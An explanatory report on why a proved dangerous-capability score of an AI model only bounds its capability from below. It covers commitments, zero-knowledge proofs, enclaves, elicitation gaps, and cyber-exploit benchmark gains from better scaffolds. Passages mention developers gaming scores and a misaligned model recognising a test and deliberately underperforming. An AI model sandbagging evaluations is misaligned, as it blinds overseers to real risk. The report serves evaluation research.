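# Why a proved dangerous-capability score is only a lower bound

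## What a proved capability score says

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or growing a pathogen. Developers run these tests on language models, and regulators and outside researchers use the results to judge what safeguards a model needs. For the most capable models, regulators and researchers have had to take the developer's word for the score. The developer doesn't release the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to a text), so outsiders who rerun the test can't be sure they are testing the same model.

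Cryptographers have found a way for a developer to publish a score with a mathematical proof that one particular secret model earned it on stated tasks and under stated conditions. This report calls that a proved score. The same model can do badly under one set of conditions and well under another, and most of these conditions concern things outside the model.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with tasks. In a cyber evaluation, the model might have to retrieve a secret string from a deliberately vulnerable server. The tester writes prompts that tell the model what to do and, for longer tasks, also a scaffold, which is a program that lets the model act in steps, keep notes and call tools such as a command line. The tester also chooses sampling settings. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around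 it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, a seed fixes the random draws so that others can repeat them, and other settings cap the length of an answer or the number of attempts. A grading rule turns the model's answers into points, which add up to a score. There may also be a threshold, the score at which a rule or a company policy requires safeguards or a halt.

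Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a trained model's best performance, through prompts, sampling budget, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques ranging from carefully crafted prompts to access to external tools, and states that their purpose is to avoid underestimating what models can do.

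Even the most routine of these choices can change a score. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model a multiple-choice exam and told it to reply with a single letter, but sometimes it replied with something else. The same answers scored 51.4% when every question was counted and 57.4% when replies that the grading program could not read were left out.

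Official guidance on how to make such choices is new. NIST, the American standards agency, was taking comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover the tests that matter most for cyber capability, which are tests of agents (models that act through a scaffold). It leaves them out because they raise extra questions about how to design the scaffold and configure the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works.

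The rest of this report uses an invented example. A developer has a secret model, and company policy requires extra safeguards if the model meets a threshold of 50 out of 100 cyber tasks solved. The developer writes its own prompt and scaffold, allows one attempt per task, and fixes the temperature and seed. This set of prompts, scaffold, tools and settings is called the fixed elicitation. Under it, the model solves 31 tasks, and the developer publishes that score with a proof.

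### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Only the developer may see the weights, so the proof refers to them through a commitment, a short published value that fixes secret data without revealing them. A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later produce different weights that match the value, and hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the weights.

One way to build it comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, a protocol for auditing trained language models. They round the weights to whole numbers, lay them out in a table M, and publish one value for each row:

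Cᵢ = Mᵢ₁g₁ + Mᵢ₂g₂ + … + ρᵢh

Here g₁, g₂ and so on, and h, are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to express one in terms of the others. The commitment is binding because finding a second row with the same Cᵢ would mean finding such a relation. This is a form of the discrete logarithm problem, which much of modern cryptography assumes is infeasible to solve. The last term hides the row's contents. The developer draws ρᵢ at random and keeps it secret, so Cᵢ looks like a random group element whatever the row contains. Without this term, anyone who guessed a row's contents could confirm the guess by recomputing the commitment.

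A commitment can be much smaller than the weights it fixes. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Its commitment for a model with 400 billion weights is 6.5 megabytes, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

With the weights fixed, the developer can prove things about them. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement about secret data is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. Such a proof system has to have three properties:

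- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability. Liang and colleagues put the security of their scheme at about 127 bits, which is to say that the chance of a false value slipping through is around one in 2¹²⁷.
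- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and gains no further information about the weights or about the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer.

These theorems describe a protocol, and a running program might deviate from it. The FlashProve team stated and proved all three properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and code match, and that someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. A regulator who relies on a proved score therefore also relies on a software audit, but the code is public, so this audit is much easier to get than an audit of secret weights.

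### The proved statement

Write A for the architecture (the layout of the network, without the weights), C for the published commitment, T for the tasks, E for the fixed elicitation, G for the grading rule and s for the score. Write θ for the secret weights and r for the secret random numbers inside the commitment. The statement is then:

∃ θ, r such that Commit(θ, r) = C and Score(A, θ; E, T, G) = s

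A proved capability score means that there are weights that open the published commitment and produce that score when run in the declared architecture on the given tasks under the given elicitation.

| Part | Who sees it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | everyone | the design of the developer's network |
| Commitment C | everyone | a value on the developer's website |
| Tasks T | everyone, or at least the auditor and the developer | 100 cyber tasks |
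| Fixed elicitation E | everyone | the developer's prompt, scaffold, tools, temperature and seed |
| Grading rule G | everyone | one point for each task solved |
| Score s | everyone | 31 |
| Weights θ, random numbers r | the developer | the secret model |
| The model's answers | the developer, or everyone | 100 attempts at an attack |

Proof systems of this type show that the prover knows weights and random numbers that open the commitment. This is a stronger claim than "there are weights," which is slightly loose. The random terms make a perfectly hiding commitment compatible with any weights, so the looser claim, taken literally, would be true for every score that some conceivable model could earn. The commitment is also binding, so the prover cannot know a second set of weights and random numbers that opens it, which ties the 31 to one model.

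The last row of the table is a matter of choice. The easier option is to publish every answer with its own proof and let readers grade them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a competitor could use published answers to train a copycat model, and describes a further proof that also covers the grading and reveals only the total. Hiding the answers is more important for a cyber test, because a successful answer may be a working attack. The further proof is also harder to produce when the answer is a program, because it has to cover each token the model generated, their order, and the execution of the finished program.

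The symbol ∃ applies only to θ and r. The statement takes the elicitation E as given, as it does the tasks. The prover runs the model once under E and proves the resulting score, without trying a second prompt or taking a maximum over prompts. A different elicitation E′ would give a different statement, with its own score and its own proof, so a verifier who checks the proof for E does not learn from it whether the score under E′ is higher.

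This is also why the seed belongs in E. If the developer could pick the seed after seeing the results, it could rerun the test until it got a score it liked, then give a valid proof of that score. The threshold is not part of the statement, so the reader compares 31 with 50 afterwards.

### Committing before the test appears

The idea of proving an evaluation goes back at least to South and colleagues, whose version already has most of the parts. The developer runs its private model on a dataset and attaches to each output a proof containing a hash of the weights, a digital fingerprint that serves as the commitment. Readers can then check that a model exists that gives the claimed result. Later, a user who suspects that the developer has switched models can demand a proof for any single answer and check whether the hash matches. South and colleagues tested only tiny models, including a language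 model with about 250,000 parameters, while the model behind FlashProve, less than three years later, had 400 billion.

In South and colleagues' design, the choice of benchmark is public, so a developer could look up the questions, train on them, commit to the resulting weights and prove an excellent score. Every step of the proof would be valid. The researchers acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

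The zkLLMPoT protocol, from October 2026, deals with this particular trick through the order of its steps:

1. The auditor fixes the objective, which is the rule that turns the model's output into a number, and the range of values it will accept. The trainer compiles the architecture and the objective into a fixed list of arithmetic constraints.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and reveals them.
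4. The trainer runs the committed model on those sequences and proves the resulting value.

The proof in step four works backwards through the network. A claim about the final output reduces to a claim about the last layer's weights and a claim about that layer's input. That input is the output of the layer before it, so the same reduction repeats, layer by layer, back to the input text. The auditor checks that each claim is consistent with the next. Finally, it compares the claims about the text with the sequences it sent, and the claims about the weights with the commitment from step two.

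The trainer sees the test only after committing to the model, so it cannot overfit the weights to the questions or swap in a different network or scoring rule. Liang and colleagues had in mind a trainer who wants a high score, but a developer being tested for dangerous capability has reason to want a low one. The developer in the invented example would rather score below 50, and if it knew the 100 tasks in advance, it could train the model to fail them. Committing to the model before seeing the test prevents this too, but it does not stop a developer from training the model to do badly at cyber tasks in general before the commitment.

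In zkLLMPoT the auditor supplies all the input text, including any prompt, but in the invented example the developer supplies the prompt and scaffold. The developer should publish both with the commitment, before the auditor reveals the tasks. This stops it from picking a prompt because it works poorly on those tasks, though the published prompt may still be bad at eliciting the model's capabilities.

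zkLLMPoT does not yet prove a score on a test like the invented one. The paper estimates the computing resources needed by measuring parts of the computation separately, using synthetic numbers in the dimensions of real models of up to 13 billion parameters, and adding up the results. The value it certifies comes from a single pass over given text and is by default the model's loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts that text. An agent working through a cyber task produces hundreds of replies, each depending on what its tools returned. FlashProve, unlike zkLLMPoT, proves whole generated replies; in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Proving a score of 31 would also require showing that every new input followed from the previous reply and the tool's output according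 to the published scaffold. An auditor who ran the sandbox and kept the logs could presumably check that part without cryptography.

Liang and colleagues also warn that each of their certificates covers one stated objective on one set of sequences and "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

The commitment is also useful after the test. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and would let an auditor check whether the deployed model is the one outsiders tested or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

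### Trusted hardware as the alternative

A developer can get a similar statement without zero-knowledge proofs. Schnabl and colleagues use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, where even the machine's owner cannot see or interfere with it. The developer uploads its model and the auditor uploads its test program and data, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test and releases one aggregate result. The hardware then signs a record linking that result to hashes of the model, test program and data, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. Anyone can check the signature in a public log.

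An enclave audit replaces the mathematics with trust in the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from more than one vendor, so that each reader can decide which signature to believe, but they concede that the weights or test questions might leak from any additional enclave. But the method is flexible, because an enclave can run scaffolds and grading rules as ordinary programs, without anyone having to translate them into arithmetic constraints. The auditor can also keep its questions secret from the developer during and after the test.

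The same applies to the elicitation. The team ran its multiple-choice exam using one prompt with no worked examples, a temperature of 0.25 and a seed of 1337. It chose the model's settings after some local experimentation, as reasonable values for a demonstration. An enclave that ran the invented evaluation would likewise produce a signed record of the specific model, prompt, scaffold and 100 tasks used, along with the score of 31.

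## Why the score bounds capability from below only

A cryptographic proof and an enclave's signature both show that the model scored 31 when run in one particular way. Someone worried about misuse wants to know how well the model would do for a person who worked hard to get the most out of it. The score of 31 is only a lower bound on that, because the model might score higher when run another way.

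### The inequality

M is the committed model and e is one method of elicitation. S(M, e) is the expected score of M under e, the average over many runs with fresh random seeds. The developer's score of 31 comes from a single run, so it estimates this average and may be somewhat above or below it.

Two letters from the proved statement change their meaning here. E now stands for the elicitation class, the set of methods that count, and e₀ for the developer's fixed elicitation. C(M) now stands for elicited capability, where C alone was the commitment. Every method in the class costs at most some limit B, say $10,000 of computing and a month of one engineer's time. Elicited capability is the highest expected score that any of these methods gets from the model:

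C(M) = max { S(M, e) : e ∈ E }, where E = { e : cost(e) ≤ B }

Without the cost limit, C(M) would not measure the model's dangerous capability. An expert could solve all 100 cyber tasks and paste the solutions into the prompt, and any model able to copy text would score 100.

The derivation takes one line. The maximum of a set is at least as large as every member, so for every e in E,

S(M, e) ≤ C(M)

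The developer's method e₀ belongs to E, since the developer had the resources to run it. Elicited capability is therefore at least S(M, e₀), which is about 31. The elicitation gap, C(M) − S(M, e₀), is zero or more, but the proof does not show how large it is. The same proof could come from a model with an elicited capability of 31, which is below the threshold of 50, or from one with an elicited capability of 90, which is above it.

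### "Some method" and "every method"

The developer would like to claim that its model stays under the threshold. Compare that claim with what one run supports:

- Some method reaches 31: ∃ e ∈ E such that S(M, e) ≥ 31
- No method reaches 50: ∀ e ∈ E, S(M, e) < 50

One run is enough to support the first claim, that the model can score at least 31, unless the score was lucky. The second claim, that it can score no higher, is about every member of E, but the proof covers only one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible hundred-token prompts, even with the scaffold and tools fixed. Ten more proofs would replace 31 with the best of the eleven scores, but the other prompts would remain untested.

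A small sample is less informative because similar prompts don't always give similar scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, cite a large body of research in which rewording a question, changing its format or adding distractions shifts a model's results. They treat these shifts as systematic rather than as the random noise assumed in a standard test model.

The same asymmetry is central to Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argue that completing a task proves a model can do it, but that when a model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its abilities well. A new scaffold alone has sometimes multiplied a model's score.

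How far such a lower bound falls short depends on how sensitive the tests are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale and take as their estimate ŷ the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is y* and r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, then

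P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to y*

Suppose the true level is 60, the threshold is 50, and the tests' sensitivity, r, is a constant 0.05 per point. The tests then detect a danger above the threshold only 39% of the time (1 − e^−0.5), and the estimate falls short of the true level by 19 points on average. Doubling r raises the detection rate to 63% and cuts the average shortfall to 10 points. Nobody knows r for a real set of tests, and Bova and colleagues concede that it will usually be hard to determine.

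Their model also assumes that a test never detects danger above the true level, so the estimate can't be too high, but a real score can be. A score of 31 is a lower bound only if the system that got it counts as M, the score reflects ability, and the committed weights are the ones that matter. Any conclusion about harm also requires the tasks to resemble real attacks.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

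*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity (its architecture, parameters, version and any fine-tuning) from the context in which it runs, such as its tools, temperature and token budget. A model given a new tool is therefore still the same model, while fine-tuning produces a different one, with different weights and a different commitment.

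The elicitation class must include fine-tuning, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them. We can treat e as a recipe that starts from M's weights and can change them. If the recipe needs few enough resources, the resulting score counts towards C(M). To prove such a score, the developer would need a second commitment for the new weights and evidence that the stated training produced them from the old ones.

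The cost limit thus decides what counts towards C(M). It doesn't decide whether the ability was M's to begin with, and that is harder.

A model that cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers may get nearly every product right with a calculator, because it only has to recognise when to use the calculator and enter the right numbers. A criminal with the model will also have a calculator, so the score with the calculator belongs in C(M), but it would be odd to credit the model with the arithmetic. Testers can measure the model's share by giving the same tool to a fixed script. If a script that only ran an off-the-shelf vulnerability scanner solved 25 of the 100 cyber tasks, a model that solved 31 with that scanner would have added six.

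*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes a finer version of this comparison by defining two kinds of capability. A model's natural capability is its success rate when it works alone, and its intrinsic capability is its success rate when testers give it correct answers to the steps the task depends on, much as a calculator does for arithmetic steps.

Suppose fine-tuning on 100 worked solutions raises the model's score from 31 to 60. The solutions could show the model what a good answer looks like, but they could hardly contain most of what there is to know about breaking into servers. Much of that knowledge was presumably already in the weights.

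Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure this. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer is to it, in bits (−log₂ of the probability that the model gives that answer). They add these up and subtract what the finished model would pay for the same number of new examples:

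EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i, L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and the total measures how much useful information the model learned from the data.

On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses has a loss of one bit per question. A model that guesses five times, learns the format, and then has a loss of 0.1 bits per question has absorbed 4.5 bits. A model whose loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 over a million questions has absorbed about 450,000 bits. Both models start at chance and end up equally accurate, but training seems to have elicited an ability in the first and taught it to the second.

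The number of examples is only a rough guide, because Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule. A hundred examples could teach a model about an unpublished software flaw it could not have known about.

If a model is fine-tuned on millions of examples, the examples could contain the whole ability. A network that had never seen a line of code might learn the same skill from them, so a high score would mostly reflect the data and the computing budget. Whether this kind of fine-tuning counts towards C(M) depends on whose resources the cost limit is meant to describe. A government might have such a dataset, but a small criminal group does not. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a model a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

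There is no agreed line between these cases. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that a language model gives nearly every string of text some probability above zero. In principle, almost any model could therefore produce a working attack by chance. They propose asking instead what a model can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviour already achievable within that budget more frequent, and as creation if it makes new behaviour achievable.

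Their mathematics also explains why a modest amount of training can look like a new ability. For a common kind of reward training, the odds of behaviour a against behaviour b afterwards are given by

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

where p is the probability before training, q the probability after it, R the reward, and β the strength of the pull towards the original model. Let a be a successful attack that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts, let b be everything else, and let success earn one extra point of reward. At β = 0.2, training raises the success rate to 1.5%, and at β = 0.1 to 69%. The model could already produce the attack, so Li and Liu would call both results elicitation.

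They accept that tool use may create a capability, although testers routinely count tools as elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if it requires explicit training, so even the capability in the 100-example case would count as absent. These distinctions don't affect the inequality, which requires only that e₀ belong to E, but they matter to anyone who claims that the model already had the ability at release.

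### Scores that are too high

Luck is the easiest source of error to quantify. If we treat the 100 tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, then under the binomial distribution a model with a success rate of 23.4% would solve 31 or more just 5% of the time. That rate is the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit, so the proved score of 31 supports a lower bound of about 23 at that confidence level.

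If groups of tasks share the same flaw, there are effectively fewer than 100 tasks, and the lower bound drops. Choosing the best of several results also reduces the bound, because the best result is often a lucky one. If an auditor collects twenty proved scores, keeps the highest and wants the same 5% risk of error overall, a top score of 31 supports a lower bound of only 18.9.

Guessing raises scores more on some tests than on others. In one of the test theories that Jo and Wilson describe, a test-taker with all the skills for a question may slip and get it wrong, and one without them may guess right. Ignoring slips, a model that can solve a fraction a of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g will score a + (1 − a)g on average. On an exam with four options per question, g is 0.25, so a score of 31% corresponds to being able to solve just 8% of the questions. The confidence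 limit of 23.4% is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. In a cyber test where the model has to retrieve a long secret string, g is practically zero, so the score needs practically no correction for guessing.

The training data may also have contained the solutions. Suppose ten of the 100 cyber tasks had public walkthroughs and the model solved all ten from memory. It solved 21 of the other 90, or 23%. Committing to the weights before the auditor reveals the tasks doesn't prevent this if the walkthroughs were online years earlier. The score of 31 remains correct for those 100 tasks, and a model that has memorized an attack can still carry it out. But the score is too high as an estimate for new tasks, which is usually what people want to know.

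Shortcuts and grading errors can also inflate the score. An agent might find the secret string in a log file that the testers forgot to delete, or a faulty grading program might accept a string that the agent copied from the instructions. The cryptographic proof would still be valid in both cases.

If the grading program instead misses correct answers, the score falls but is still a lower bound. An auditor who wants to rely on the score of 31 should therefore spend most of their time reading all 31 successes to see how the model achieved them.

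### The integer version and the original

The committed model may differ slightly from the model that people use. Developers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Proof systems work with whole numbers, and imitating floating-point rounding in them is very slow. For a model with 14 billion parameters, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving one token's passage through one of 48 blocks takes 95 seconds in whole-number arithmetic, and estimates that it would take nearly 34 hours in floating point. At that rate, the whole network would take about 67 days per token.

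Provers therefore tend to convert the model to an integer version, and the proved score belongs to that version. Solberg (2026), who tested the proof system *Sable* on openly available models, gives the most detailed measurements of the difference. Solberg ran the integer and 16-bit versions on the same text and counted how often their most probable next tokens differed. Solberg also compared them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures for FlashProve come from Solberg's account of that system, whose developers ran no task benchmark.

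| Model and proof system | Next tokens that differ | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable | 13.7% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Sable | 17.6% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable | 11.3% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve | 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text | none | none |

These rates of disagreement are high compared with a standard 8-bit compression of Qwen2.5-32B, which changed 4.5% of the tokens. If disagreements were independent, a rate of 13.7% would leave a 5% chance that two replies match for their first 20 tokens. But the scores fell by at most 1.7 points, presumably because many wordings lead to the same answer. Some changes go beyond wording. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with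 92 for the original.

All six scores fell, which suggests that a proved score tends to underestimate capability. I would not rely on that for a cyber evaluation, because the agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row and neither benchmark tests anything similar.

 

A stronger argument does not depend on which version is better. A fixed program converts the original weights into Sable's integer version, so anyone who has the original weights can run it. If the conversion uses few enough resources to belong to E, it is one more step in a recipe that starts from the original model, so the integer version's score is a lower bound on the original's elicited capability.

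The argument does need a link between the two sets of weights. As Solberg notes, the statement that Sable proves does not involve the original weights, so a developer could commit to an integer version of a weaker model. One remedy is to serve the integer version to customers, so that the tested model is also the one in use. Solberg built an engine for this that generated text for 32 requests at once at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. Another remedy is to keep the existing serving software and check its floating-point computations, which *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to do. In calibration runs on five models, Song's checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic.

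The invented developer also fixed a temperature and a seed, and the existing systems fall short here in different ways. FlashProve does not check random sampling, according to Solberg. By default, its proof covers one token, and an optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule than "the most probable token". Sable checks the sampling and the whole reply, but it is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. If each reply had its own proof, an agent that produced 200 replies per task would need 20,000 proofs for the 100 cyber tasks.

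### From test tasks to real attacks

Even if the score of 31 is flawless, it only measures performance on practice servers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cyber questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. But real targets don't come from the test set, and they can be harder or easier to attack. A practice server has a planted flaw and nobody guarding it, while a company may have security staff who notice the intrusion. But a real attacker can choose the weakest of a thousand companies and keep trying for months.

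A lower bound on the test score gives a lower bound on harm only with a separate argument about who the attackers are, which part of an attack they find difficult, and whether the tasks test that part. Whoever set the threshold at 50 must have had such an argument in mind. Bova and colleagues assume part of it when they rank all dangers on a single scale. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it is doubtful for tasks as varied as those in most cyber tests.

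People also disagree about what "capable" means, and Jo and Wilson argue that every interpretation of a score assumes a definition. The simplest theory equates capability with average performance. Another treats it as a hidden trait that some questions reveal more than others, so two models that each answer 31 questions correctly can receive different ability estimates.

Other definitions require consistency. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present if average performance over many questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so despite small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across similar tasks, since a single failure may come from an ambiguous question or a misread answer. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model is capable of a task if its chance of solving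 the task within a computing budget exceeds a set level, which rules out lucky guesses.

By these stricter definitions, the developer's 31 shows less than it seems to, because it comes from one prompt and one attempt per task. Requiring consistency makes sense for a customer who will type whatever comes to mind, but an attacker can search for the one prompt that works and reuse it, which is why C(M) takes a maximum over methods. An attacker who can recognise success doesn't always need a reliable method either, since one that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

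An old idea in philosophy is that an ability depends on what would happen if one tried, so a swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim. Similarly, a language model that refuses to attack a server may be able to do it, so a score of zero that results from refusals is not evidence of inability. For this reason, testers often use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The idea also gives another way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. Fine-tuning that removes refusals gets the model to try, whereas fine-tuning on a million worked attacks changes what it would achieve if it tried.

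It is less clear what it means for a language model to try, which matters most if a model might hold back on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, and that a model acting on its own might use abilities that testers never managed to draw out. In that case even C(M) would be too low, since it measures what people can get from the model within a budget. C(M) is the right quantity for misuse by people with that budget, but for a model pursuing its own aims, the relevant quantity is what it could do if it tried. The proved score of 31 is a lower bound on that too, though the gap may be larger.

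## How far stronger elicitation has raised scores

The proof behind the score of 31 doesn't limit how much higher the model could score with better elicitation. The best evidence of how much higher that might be comes from cases where testers gave a model the same tasks again with a better prompt, more attempts, better tools or some extra training. The gains range from zero to 95 percentage points. Most of the large gains came from removing an obstacle in the original test, such as a ban on reasoning or a model's refusal to answer.

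### Measuring a gain

The gain from replacing an old elicitation method e₀ with a new one e₁ is S(M, e₁) − S(M, e₀), measured with the same model and tasks. If the new method fits within the cost limit, elicited capability is at least S(M, e₁), so the measured gain is a lower bound on the elicitation gap.

Reusing the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the hypothetical developer swaps in a new scaffold and the score rises from 31 to 41, because the model solves 15 tasks it used to fail and fails 5 it used to solve. If the new scaffold were no better, each of those 20 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. If the developer had used 100 different tasks for the second test, a difference of at least ten points would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

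Testers also need to develop a method on one set of tasks and measure it on another. If 20 prompts each give the model a 31% chance of solving any task, the best of them will score about 40% on a set of 100 tasks, on average. A tester who reported that score would claim a nine-point gain that would disappear on new tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute has turned such precautions into a protocol for its own elicitation experiments. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against leaks of test data and account for differences between the tasks used to develop a method and those used to test it. They also look for gross failures they can fix, and report negative results so colleagues don't repeat the work. NAAIMES now also gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation experiments.

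The Institute also uses these experiments to represent attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. In the inequality, each kind of attacker has a different elicitation class, so one model has several elicited capabilities.

Few published comparisons meet the whole standard. Many change several things at once, and some testers improved their prompts after reading failures on the same tasks they then reported scores for.

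### From 5% to 100%

The largest gain was on a set of security tests from Meta, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). In one group of tests, the model receives a program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory, and has to supply an input that exploits it. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the several leading models tested, at 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

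Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the tests again. They thought the original set-up was unrealistically hard because it gave the model an entire source file and allowed it to reply only with the input string, without any reasoning. Their own scaffold, Naptime, lets the model reason at length over up to 16 steps, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime also checks automatically whether an attempt has worked.

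Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt and gave both set-ups up to 20 attempts per task, so their results separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the scaffold.

| Buffer overflow tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
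| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came from the scaffold and tools. Extra attempts at the original prompt raised its score only to 0.20, and each success was partial, worth half a point. Glazunov and Brand expected the score from that approach to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts they allowed.

Combining changes can raise a score by more than the sum of their separate gains. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 attempts alone added 0.01 and the scaffold alone added 0.39. Those gains would suggest a combined score of 0.41, but the actual score was 0.99. A tester who tried each change separately would have missed more than half of what the model could do.

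GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the Naptime scaffold. To use Naptime, a model has to request the right code, write a working script, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models could rarely do all of this in one attempt. An elaborate scaffold can therefore be a poor test of a weak model.

In a harder group of tests, the model has to crash a program through a memory error. Glazunov and Brand doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32 without changing the prompt or tools, by adding a program that detects such errors more reliably. With Naptime and 20 attempts, the score reached 0.76. They then noticed that many of the test programs contained an accidental, much easier way to cause a crash. With that removed, the score was 0.55, so some of the apparent gain had come from a flaw in the tests.

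On the corrected tests, the scaffold sometimes lowered scores. With one attempt and the better error detection both with and without the scaffold, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.22 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.22 to 0.19.

The rise from 5% to 100% is real, but it didn't show that the model was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to the daily work of security researchers, who first have to find the right place to look in a large system. Every test, by contrast, contains a bug that the model always reaches in the same way. Meta's conclusion about the 2024 models may well have been right, but its score of 0.05 was bad evidence for it.

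### Prompts and longer reasoning

In the same experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. The sentence told the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the task was to exploit a memory flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. They wrote the sentence after reading the failures on these tests, so this isn't a clean held-out result. But the sentence contains no hint about any particular program, and there is no obvious reason why it would stop working on new ones.

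Asking for more reasoning has had mixed results. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic compared different lengths of thinking on four sets of biology questions. Longer thinking improved the score on only one set, which asks the model to find errors in laboratory protocols. Experts who graded its answers to 33 questions about biological weapons observed that its thinking mode often didn't seem to help. Extra reasoning helps little when a question mostly tests whether the model knows a fact.

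### More attempts and larger budgets

Extra attempts help most when a tool can identify the successful ones, as Naptime does by detecting program crashes. Without such a check, the tester has to choose among the answers another way, such as by majority vote.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried several of these methods on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights, to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. On two biology tests, a vote among many independent answers was no better than a single answer. In cyber tasks, having the model propose several next steps at each point and pick the best one gave only minor gains.

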